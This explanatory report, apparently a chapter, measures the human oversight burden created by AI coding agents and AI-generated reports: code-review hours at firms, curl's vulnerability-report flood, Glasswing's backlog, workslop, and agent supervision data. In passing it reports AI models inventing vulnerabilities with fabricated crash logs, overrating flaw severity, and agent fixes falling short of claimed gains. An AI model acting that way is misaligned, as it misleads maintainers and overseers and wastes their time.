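Developers at firms that adopted coding agents open more pull requests than before, and each one takes longer to get approved. The best evidence comes from Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who studied the records of about 700 firms. In their latest estimates, the total labour spent reviewing code has grown by more than 40%. Many other reports of overloaded reviewers measure how long changes wait, which can double even if nobody spends more time on review.

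### From author to reviewer

As in the Copilot example, a person or an agent changes a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request. A colleague reads it, leaves comments, and either approves it or asks for changes. If changes are needed, the author revises the code and the reviewer looks again. After approval, someone merges the change into the main version of the program, and a later release delivers it to customers.

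Few other kinds of office work are logged in as much detail as code review. When a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI system drafted, the only trace may be a newer version of the file. In software, researchers can count the changes agents proposed and the rounds of revision, and see who approved the changes, across thousands of teams. Software is therefore the first field where researchers can measure both agents' output and human review on a large scale.

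Records of agent-written code and its review are incomplete. Code that an agent writes inside a developer's editor usually appears under the developer's name. A developer who reads the agent's work carefully before opening the pull request leaves no record of that review.

The logs also record when events happened rather than how long people worked. Suppose an agent opens a pull request at 10 a.m. on Monday. A reviewer starts reading it at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, spends 20 minutes on it and asks for a change. The reviewer returns to the revised version at 4 p.m. on Wednesday and approves it ten minutes later.

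| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait until a reviewer picks it up | 28 hours |
| From the start of the review to approval | 26 hours 10 minutes |
| From submission to approval | 54 hours 10 minutes |
| Reviewer's working time | 30 minutes |

People have called each of these "review time", but only the half hour counts towards the oversight workload, as part of v in the identity H = N × (s × v + k). If the reviewer had been busier, the first wait might have been 56 hours and the working time still 30 minutes. The delay makes customers wait for the fix, and the author may have forgotten the details by the time a question arrives, but neither of these effects counts as hours of oversight.

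### Seven hundred firms before and after

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The August 2026 version covers 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, calendar meetings, and tasks in Jira, a program that teams use to list and assign work. The data also show when each firm began using GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

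Their method is a staggered version of the difference-in-differences comparison in the Danish study. If one firm adopts agents in spring and another in autumn, the second can serve as a comparison for the first in the months between. This works if the two firms would have developed similarly without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the adoption date depends heavily on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm might also rewrite its review rules in the month it adopts agents, and the estimated effect of agents would then include the effect of the new rules.

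In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits (saved steps in the work) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code while a developer types, had raised the same measures by 5% to 12%, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

Finished work grew much less. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise in output of more than 12%. To check whether teams were resolving bigger issues rather than more of them, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change. The study also detected no fall in staff numbers, though for engineers alone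 it could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%.

The gap between code and finished work has been attributed to review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, comments per pull request by 35%, and the share of workers who did any reviewing by 14%. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes nearly doubled. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, that share rose by 12 percentage points from 13%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly.

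Those figures partly explain where the extra code went. A firm that used to open 100 pull requests a month would now open 123. Reviewers would send back about 31 of them, up from 13, so the number that pass without changes would rise only from 87 to 92.

Data on individual GitHub developers show the same pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. These estimates are larger than Chen and Stratton's partly because they cover people who use the tools, whereas a firm that has adopted agents still employs developers who rarely use them.

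A loss between writing and releasing code may have causes other than review. People may save their work more often when an agent does the typing. Product decisions, security checks and testing can also hold up a release. An article published by O'Reilly lists several such delays, and reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks on her team. Chen and Stratton have stronger evidence that review in particular is responsible, because they observed the reviews.

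### The November update

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, adding data up to August and reducing the sample to 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the new results, which change one of the main findings.

| Change after adopting agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
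| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Time from submission to merge (March) or approval (August) | +49% | +56% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline |

The widely repeated claim that agents produce more code but no more software is therefore out of date, or at least doubtful. The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the August version's upper limit of 12%. The estimate may have risen because agents improved, firms learned to use them, or the sample was different. Finished work still grew less than half as fast as pull requests.

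The update also comes closest to measuring the oversight workload. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. At those rates, a developer who used to spend eight hours a week writing code and two reviewing it would now spend about 6.2 hours writing and 2.9 reviewing. The total would fall by about an hour, but review's share of it would grow from a fifth to almost a third.

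Review labour rose by 43% and the number of pull requests by 36%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, but each pull request took 56% longer to get approved. This suggests that most of the added delay was waiting rather than review work, though the comparison is rough because both percentages are estimates and nobody timed the reviewers.

The update divides the delay into the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9%, and "active review", which grew by 58.5%. Active review probably also counts elapsed time rather than working time, like the 26 hours in the Monday example. If reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each pull request, with 36% more pull requests to review, their total working time would have more than doubled.

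Because more pull requests arrive and each stays open longer, a typical firm would have about twice as many awaiting approval at any moment as before. That may be why developers say they are swamped even where review hours have grown less.

### More work, weaker drafts or stricter rules?

The volume of pull requests alone can explain longer waits. As the earlier queueing examples showed, a little more work is enough to put an already busy reviewer well behind. If labour per pull request rose by only 6%, volume also accounts for most of the growth in review labour.

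Higher volume does not explain why reviewers send back a larger share of what they read. A hurried reviewer would be more likely to approve changes. In the example of the firm with 123 pull requests, 16 would have come back if reviewers had kept requesting changes at the old rate of 13%. About 31 came back, up from 13, so volume accounts for only three of the 18 extra.

Weaker drafts are a more likely reason that reviewers found more faults. Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to change both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. Pull requests did not get bigger, so the increase did not come just from having more lines to read.

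Code submitted for review can get worse even if an agent writes code as well as a person does. People who spend a day writing a change reread it many times, but if an agent gives them the same change in ten minutes, they may glance at it once and open a pull request. The reviewer then finds the problems that the author used to find, so some of the growth in review would be checking that has moved from author to reviewer.

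Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the paper with data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, concluded that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Jellyfish sells its product to managers who are spending money on AI tools, and may prefer results that interest them without alarming them. But its conclusion could be right even if drafts have become weaker, because reviewers may catch the extra faults before the code is finished.

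Review rules may also have tightened. Chen and Stratton also interviewed 21 people, and Woodruff and Pipeline Mag both mention an engineer whose company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. Only one person on this engineer's project could give that approval, and that person looked at the work about once a week. With weekly reviews, the average change waits three and a half days, even if it takes only ten minutes to read. The rule reduced oversight capacity because it disqualified reviewers who could previously approve changes. A senior engineer may also ask for more changes than a junior colleague would, which would make the drafts look worse than they are.

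One interview cannot show how common such rules are, but a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, gives some reason to think they are not the main cause. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 14% of the engineers and managers surveyed said their organisation had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Reviewers who distrust code they know came from an agent can still be stricter without a written rule.

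The rise in comments is weaker evidence for any of these explanations than it looks, because AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026. If Chen and Stratton's count includes AI comments, and there were almost none before, people left only about 4% more comments on each pull request.

A firm's overall average can't show whether reviewers have become stricter or drafts have become worse, because it mixes the two effects. Separating them would require comparing human-written and agent-written code within the same firm. If reviewers now send back more of the code that people write, standards have risen, but if they send back more only when an agent wrote the code, the drafts are worse.

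In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of a comparison group of 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan could not link these changes to agents. The clearest effect Awan could link to agents was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer, which gives reviewers more to read but may also make the code easier to follow.

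Reviews became quicker in the public projects Awan studied and slower at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. One possible reason is that a firm can require particular people to review code, whereas many public projects rely on whoever has time. The firms also pay for software that tracks their engineers, so they may supervise code more closely than most firms do.

Volume probably explains most of the growth in hours, and weaker drafts much of the growth in revisions. The contribution of stricter rules is unknown. A firm's best response depends on the cause. Extra reviewers help with volume, but only better agents or more careful authors help with poor drafts. If an approval rule causes long waits, the firm may need more people who are allowed to approve.

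### Figures from the software industry

Companies that sell tools to engineering managers have also published or sponsored figures, and each has a reason to want managers to worry about review.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, published figures in 2025 on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. LinearB, which sells software for tracking and speeding up development work, analysed 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 organisations, according to Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the LeadDev survey, which had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe.

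| | What it reported | What that measures |
|---|---|---|
| Faros AI | Review time 91% higher in teams that used AI heavily | Probably elapsed time |
| LinearB | Agent-written pull requests wait far longer for a reviewer | Waiting only |
| LeadDev | 45% call review capacity the biggest bottleneck | Opinion |

None of these measures counts the hours people spend on review. The Faros result is the easiest to misread as a near doubling of reviewers' work. Teams that used AI heavily also merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. Together, these figures imply about five times as much changed code, yet the teams completed only 21% more tasks. If the reported review time had all been working time, reviewers would have spent about a quarter less time on each line. The comparison is also weaker than following the same firm over time, because teams that take up AI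 eagerly may do different kinds of work from other teams.

The sources also disagree most about the size of pull requests. Faros found much larger ones, and Kerner reports that they are growing, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change. Studies of public projects suggest that size depends on the agent and how people use it. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tended to be smaller than people's and to touch fewer places, with Copilot's especially small. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found smaller changes from Copilot, but no uniform pattern across agents, and suggests that people may give Claude more complicated jobs. A firm can therefore choose to keep pull requests small, which makes them easier to review.

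LinearB's finding concerns how reviewers set priorities. They may leave an agent's pull request until last because they expect it to be hard to follow, or because no colleague is waiting for the answer. In the Copilot example, the developer who assigned the bug is waiting, but can start another job in the meantime. A long wait can be followed by very little review work. For example, a team that lets agents' changes sit for a week and then closes them unread spends no time reviewing them.

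LeadDev asked people what was holding them back, which logs don't record, but the answers depend on who chose to take part and what they had been reading. Half of the respondents said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, close to what Chen and Stratton measured. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that managers used to have to choose which ideas were worth building because engineering time was expensive, and that review is now "the only gate left". His company sells help with review, but his point is consistent with code becoming cheaper to produce. A manager who once rejected a weak idea in a five-minute meeting may now leave a reviewer to reject it after reading the code.

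The Hyrax article also cites CircleCI, a company that runs software teams' automatic builds and tests. In CircleCI's data on nearly 29 million runs, the median team's activity on separate copies of the code, where changes begin, grew by 15% in a year, while activity on the main version, where finished changes go, fell by 7%. Faulty code, slow review or abandoned experiments could each explain this, and the data doesn't show which did.

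### Pull requests that nobody reviewed

Many changes go through no recorded review. The most used public source on this is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. By one count, 61% of those pull requests received no review, which would put recorded coverage, s, at 39%.

The missing reviews could be good news, because some may reflect time saved or checking that GitHub could not record. Many GitHub projects belong to one person, who may have watched the agent work, read the result and merged it without leaving a formal review. Some changes correct a spelling mistake in the instructions, and an owner may rightly accept those at a glance. Others pass thorough automatic tests, which may be all the checking they need.

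The lack of review on 61% of agents' pull requests could also mean that nobody looked at them. An owner who receives ten plausible changes in an evening may merge them all unread, or may close them all unread, which wastes the agent's work but lets no faults through. A count of reviews doesn't distinguish between these cases. To interpret it, a researcher would need to know how many of the unreviewed changes were merged, how risky they were, and how often people review each other's changes in the same projects. If, for example, 55% of human-written pull requests in those projects also went without review, the agents' 61% would be unremarkable.

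The surest test is to recheck changes that people accepted. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Merged, Not Measured* for agents' attempts to make software faster. They started with 71,677 agent pull requests from AIDev, identified 1,262 performance problems agents had tried to fix, and re-ran 30 of the fixes that project owners had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered.

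So two in five of these merged fixes did not do what they were meant to do. Thirty is a small sample, and speed is unusually hard to judge by reading code, since a reviewer has to run the program and measure it. Only 11% of all the agents' performance fixes came with a test to measure speed. An obvious bug in an invoice date would be easier to spot. Still, the result is a reason not to treat approval as proof of checking, because a merged fix may have had no reviewer, a careless one, or a careful one without the means to test it.

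### Hours, time per task and errors

The software evidence is strongest on total hours. According to the November estimates, review labour rose by about 43% at firms that adopted agents, and no comparable figure exists for any other profession. The figure covers only review, and the time developers spend instructing agents and watching them work may be counted as coding, so the true oversight workload could have grown faster. It could also have grown more slowly at firms that do not pay to track their engineers and are less likely to insist on review.

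Whether agents have increased review hours per task depends on what counts as a task. Review labour per pull request hardly changed, but review labour per resolved issue rose by about a quarter, because total review labour grew by 43% and the number of resolved issues by only 14%. A resolved issue is closer to what a customer would recognise as a finished job. By that measure, agents have so far increased the time spent on oversight, though the fall in coding time has offset some or all of the increase. These figures are averages across many kinds of work, so they are weak evidence of how a skilled user's time per task changes as agents improve.

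The evidence is thinnest on whether reviewers still catch errors. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer. Before writing about the paper, Woodruff had claimed in an essay that most teams were rubber-stamping reviews and shipping code that broke more often. He withdrew the first claim because the paper showed reviews becoming slower and more rigorous, and the second because bug reports had not risen. Slower reviews, more revisions and no significant rise in bug reports suggest that reviewers at these firms were still reading the code. But a bug is reported only after someone notices it, and some stay hidden for months. Woodruff also points out that the paper has no data on outages, which matter more than the number of bugs.

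Firms are limited in how quickly they can add review capacity because reviewers need to know the code. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer had already worked with the code. Even an excellent programmer cannot replace that reviewer in their first week at the firm.

In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. These results depend on how the model combines coding with review, but they show why managers will want faster reviews. Managers can speed up reviews with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting people approve code they have not read, and the average time to approval falls either way.

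## What happens to people who must review AI output they did not ask for?

At a software firm, a manager who sees the review queue growing can tell developers to slow down. Nobody can give that order to strangers who send bug reports to a volunteer project. The strangers also have little reason to send fewer reports when checking takes too long, because the volunteers do the checking.

### How cheap sending fills someone else's week

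Suppose strangers send improvements to a free program that volunteers maintain. Each submission takes a sender 8 hours to prepare and the volunteers 1.5 hours to check. Ten arrive in a month, so the senders work 80 hours and the volunteers 15. AI agents then cut the sender's time to half an hour per submission. If the elasticity is 1, the middle case in the earlier model of demand, ten submissions a month become 160. The senders still work 80 hours in total, but the volunteers now have 240 hours of review, and the senders bear none of that extra work.

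If the senders had also had to do the checking, each submission would still have taken them 2 hours, down from 9.5. They would have sent about 48 submissions and spent 71 hours checking them. The volunteers therefore spent about 170 of their 240 hours only because senders could ignore the time review takes.

Faster reviewing helps these volunteers more than it helps a team that requests the work it reviews, because it doesn't make submitting work any easier. Halving the time per review to 45 minutes would halve the volunteers' load to 120 hours, unless quicker answers encouraged people to submit more.

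The eight hours of preparation also used to discourage people with little to offer. Suppose half of the original ten submissions were worth accepting, but only one in ten of the 150 new ones is. The number of good submissions rises from 5 to 20. But if the volunteers still have only 15 hours, they can read just ten of the 160. If they choose those ten at random, they will find about one good submission instead of five.

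### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. A small group of maintainers, led by Daniel Stenberg, decides which changes to accept and assesses reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four of these reports a week, as Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A team of seven handled them. Assessing one report could take anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

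curl paid rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, and AI models made it easy to invent one. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects a report about a function that did not exist, complete with a made-up record of the crash. In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI-generated bug reports. curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February.

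The invented reports nearly disappeared that spring, but accurate ones took their place. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by Stenberg, reports that the volume doubled again and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities went back up to about 15%. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post that Willison quotes in *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports a day had arrived for several days that month.

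Accurate reports can take longer to assess than invented ones. A maintainer can dismiss a report once they find that the function it describes does not exist, but they have to understand a plausible report before judging it. Better AI therefore raised both the number of reports (N) and the time each one took (v). If each report took three hours of the team's combined time, ten reports a day would take each of seven people more than four hours a day.

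People who receive junk can stop reading it, but curl's maintainers can't safely ignore reports that are usually right. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed, and that some maintainers also sell support to customers who expect secure releases. The project can't quietly drop minor vulnerabilities either. If it refuses to list a genuine one in the public catalogue, the person who reported it can appeal and someone else will create the entry.

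According to *Copilot or Culprit?*, Log4j's maintainers said AI-generated security reports had taken up a lot of volunteers' time and disrupted development. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of open-source projects' rules on AI, quotes the FastAPI project calling low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort".

### Was the work always needed?

A false report wastes all the time people spend on it, but a true one reveals an existing flaw that an attacker might have found first. Somebody needed to fix that flaw anyway, so the report brings work forward instead of creating it. Stenberg's slides suggest that the wave of reports will probably slow eventually, which makes sense if researchers are working through a stock of old flaws, though new code will keep adding to that stock.

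Many reports are true but unimportant. In autumn 2026, curl asked Anthropic to scan its code after Anthropic had found a serious vulnerability in it. The scan returned 45 findings. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg counts five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real defect, but only five (11%) identified a security problem.

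Some of the bugs that AI finds in curl appear only when a program combines curl's options in a way that no real program is likely to. Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that treating these bugs as vulnerabilities protects no users and makes work for everyone who has to respond. Although the reports are accurate, it is hard to argue that this work was always needed.

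### More flaws than fixes

Finding possible flaws is now much cheaper than checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The largest public record of this imbalance comes from Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic began in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities with AI. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. By early November, it had marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine).

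Anthropic (2026) puts the number of fixes at 629 on its dashboard, which counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same counts in May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
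| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The necessary work is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong, some are duplicates, and some describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably decide not to fix.

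VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article, reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same two months, from the 421 given for September in VulnCheck's own earlier analysis, so fixing was slow but had not stalled. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a commercial reason to cast doubt on a rival source.

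Anthropic has taken on some of the checking by engaging six outside firms to examine its models' findings before maintainers see them. It calls this human review "the rate limiting step". By November, the firms had examined 6,376 of 37,966 findings and judged 94% of those valid. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Checking those reports fell to projects that often rely on volunteers.

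Exaggerated warnings make the queue harder to manage. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude (Anthropic's AI model) and the maintainers rated the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nine in ten reports are marked urgent, maintainers can't use that rating to decide which to read first.

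### Workslop among colleagues

Teachers who check homework for signs of a chatbot receive AI output they did not ask for, and so do office workers. Some of what office workers receive is workslop, AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to repair or complete, such as a long report that omits the one figure its reader needs.

The best-known figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran it with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, and Harvard Business Review published the results. According to Fortune (2025), 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month and spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. The researchers used these answers and respondents' reported salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million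 a year for an organisation of 10,000.

The two costs agree only if the $186 applies just to the people who had received workslop, because $9 million a year spread over all 10,000 workers is about $75 a month each.

Most of the two hours may have nothing to do with AI. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told AB magazine that people spent only about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, the extra cost is about a sixth of $186, or $31 a month. If a sender saved an hour by letting AI write a document and a colleague spent an extra 20 minutes on it, their employer would gain 40 minutes overall, but the colleague would be worse off.

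All of these figures rely on memory because nobody timed the repairs, and people may remember an infuriating afternoon better than five minutes spent fixing a summary. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and the 20-minute difference depends on their estimate of how long they would have spent dealing with the colleague's work if it had been done without AI. The survey is good evidence that many people have had this experience, but its time estimates are weak.

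### Remedies aimed at senders

Most remedies make sending more expensive or less rewarding. Each also turns away some people whose contributions are worth having.

| Remedy | What it saves | Honest contributors it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| End rewards | Reading reports that people send only in the hope of money | Researchers who earn a living from rewards |
| Require a demonstration of the flaw | Trying to reproduce it | Users who saw a rare crash and can't make it happen again |
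| Require a working fix | Writing one | People who can spot a flaw but don't know the code |
| Limit open submissions per person | Reviewing many unfinished changes at once | Experts with many good changes ready |
| Charge a refundable deposit | Reading reports that the senders themselves doubt | People with little money or no easy way to pay |
| Rank senders by past accuracy | Reading careless senders' work first | Newcomers with no record |

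Rewards attracted so many bad reports because quick reports can be profitable even if most of them fail. If a reward is $500 and a sender values an hour at $25, a report that takes eight hours is worth sending only if its chance of success is above 40%. One that takes half an hour needs only a 2.5% chance, so people could profit even from reports as unreliable as the ones curl was getting in January.

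Ending curl's rewards removed that motive, but it may not be the main reason the reports improved afterward. The models were improving at the same time, and *Copilot or Culprit?* cites a Linux maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who saw a similar shift from poor AI reports to real ones. The total number of reports to curl kept rising after the rewards ended.

Before that, curl had asked reporters to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Such a rule mostly burdens the people who follow it. Banning offenders also failed, because they could open a new account the next day.

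Requiring a demonstration of the problem used to screen out careless reporters because it was hard to produce, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". Recipients can still run the demonstration to see whether the problem occurs, but they have to check the demonstration too. *Copilot or Culprit?* reports that maintainers reject 23.5% of AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5.1% of others. Requiring reporters to supply a fix would save curl less work than one might expect, because somebody would still have to review it and, according to Stenberg's slides, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

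In October 2026 curl cut the number of pull requests each contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. This gives people a reason to finish one change properly before sending another, but the total can still rise with the number of contributors. By late November curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and 200 people could have 400 open pull requests.

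A deposit would come closest to making senders pay for review. If a project kept a $50 deposit whenever a report proved false, a reporter with a 90% chance of being right would lose $5 on average, and one with a 5% chance would lose $47.50. Even $5 might put off a user who only wanted to help.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, favours checking flaws found by AI before reporting them. In a small AI search, he reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. Each report included evidence and followed a second check. He averaged eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic, so the number of reports alone does not explain why Anthropic's fix rate is so much lower. The projects and flaws may have differed in other ways. Checking also limits how many flaws anyone can report, because the sender has to spend time on each one.

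curl's most recent change brings in more reviewers. Since late October reporters have had to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, though attackers can read about them before a fix is out. Stenberg expected this to share the work without reducing the amount per report. By 21 November volunteers were picking up the public bug reports and proposing fixes, many with help from AI, as he wrote in his weekly email of that date. He welcomed them, but he was also spending more of his own time than before on reviewing their pull requests.

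## Do better agents and more experienced users need less supervision per task?

Unlike curl's maintainers, people who delegate work to their own agents can choose how closely to supervise them. With practice they approve fewer steps, and with better models they reach the same result in less working time. Both are good reasons to expect oversight per task to fall. It is harder to say how far it has fallen, because the best-known figures measure how often people step in rather than how long they spend, and omit most of the work of preparing a task and reviewing the result.

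### From approving steps to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, is the largest source on how people supervise agents. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission before each action. The share of sessions run on full auto-approve was about 20% among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions and more than 40% among those with 750 sessions.

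Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), and more experienced people interrupted around 9%. This fits with their greater use of auto-approve, which removes the chance to refuse a bad action before it runs, so they have to interrupt the agent while it is working instead.

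Users who interrupt more often can therefore spend much less time supervising. Suppose a task takes 40 actions over ten turns, each approval takes ten seconds and each interruption takes two minutes. A beginner who approves every action spends almost seven minutes on approvals and, on average, another minute on interruptions. An experienced user on auto-approve spends 1.8 minutes on interruptions and nothing on approvals. But if the experienced user also watches the screen for six minutes to know when to interrupt, the saving disappears. Anthropic has no figures on how long people watch.

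The company takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Its own list of reasons for interruptions only partly supports this. In 32% of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they were following the work. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without following the work closely. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

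Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. It also stopped to clarify vague requests or to ask for a password or other access. Somebody still has to answer these questions when auto-approve is on.

The comparison between beginners and experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so the experts were unusually heavy users. People who found the agent unreliable had probably given up long before. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in auto-approve may come from users discovering the setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they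 attempt harder tasks.

### The same result in fewer hours

Anthropic's figures on its own staff come closer to showing how better agents affect supervision. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The 39% fall in interventions would save no time if each one took 64% longer, which could happen if people had more of the agent's work to catch up on each time. The higher success rate also matters, because a failed attempt takes supervision and leaves the task undone. If interventions fell as much on the hardest tasks as they did overall, interventions per success on those tasks fell by about 70%.

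Better models may explain only part of the change, because the employees also had four more months of practice and the company kept improving the product. Claude itself also judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that separates the model's effect from the user's. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

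This is the best evidence that a better agent reduces the human time a task takes. The pilot randomly assigned people to models and measured working time instead of interventions, so the measure includes planning and checking. But it also includes time people spent deciding what to try, which is research as much as oversight. The pilot covered only one task, which is unusually easy to check because a computer can time the program. It also held the goal fixed, whereas an employer may respond to a saving like this by asking for a better result or more tasks.

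### Complex tasks and human involvement

Anthropic also studied single tool calls, such as one command or one edit to a file, made by agents that other companies build on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Part of the reason is probably the number of steps. Experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring more complex tasks.

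A complex task can still take more supervision than a simple one, even though people are involved in a smaller percentage of its tool calls. Suppose a simple task needs five tool calls and a complex one needs 200. At Anthropic's rates, a person would be involved in about four calls on the simple task and 134 on the complex one.

Claude judged whether a person was involved in each tool call. Anthropic's researchers checked by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the percentages as upper limits. The percentages may also miss some oversight, because a customer's staff may review the finished work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also sells agents, and it uses these findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence on what people do after the agent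 finishes.

Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output may take much more effort.

### The work before and after

Interviews provide some information that the logs don't. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

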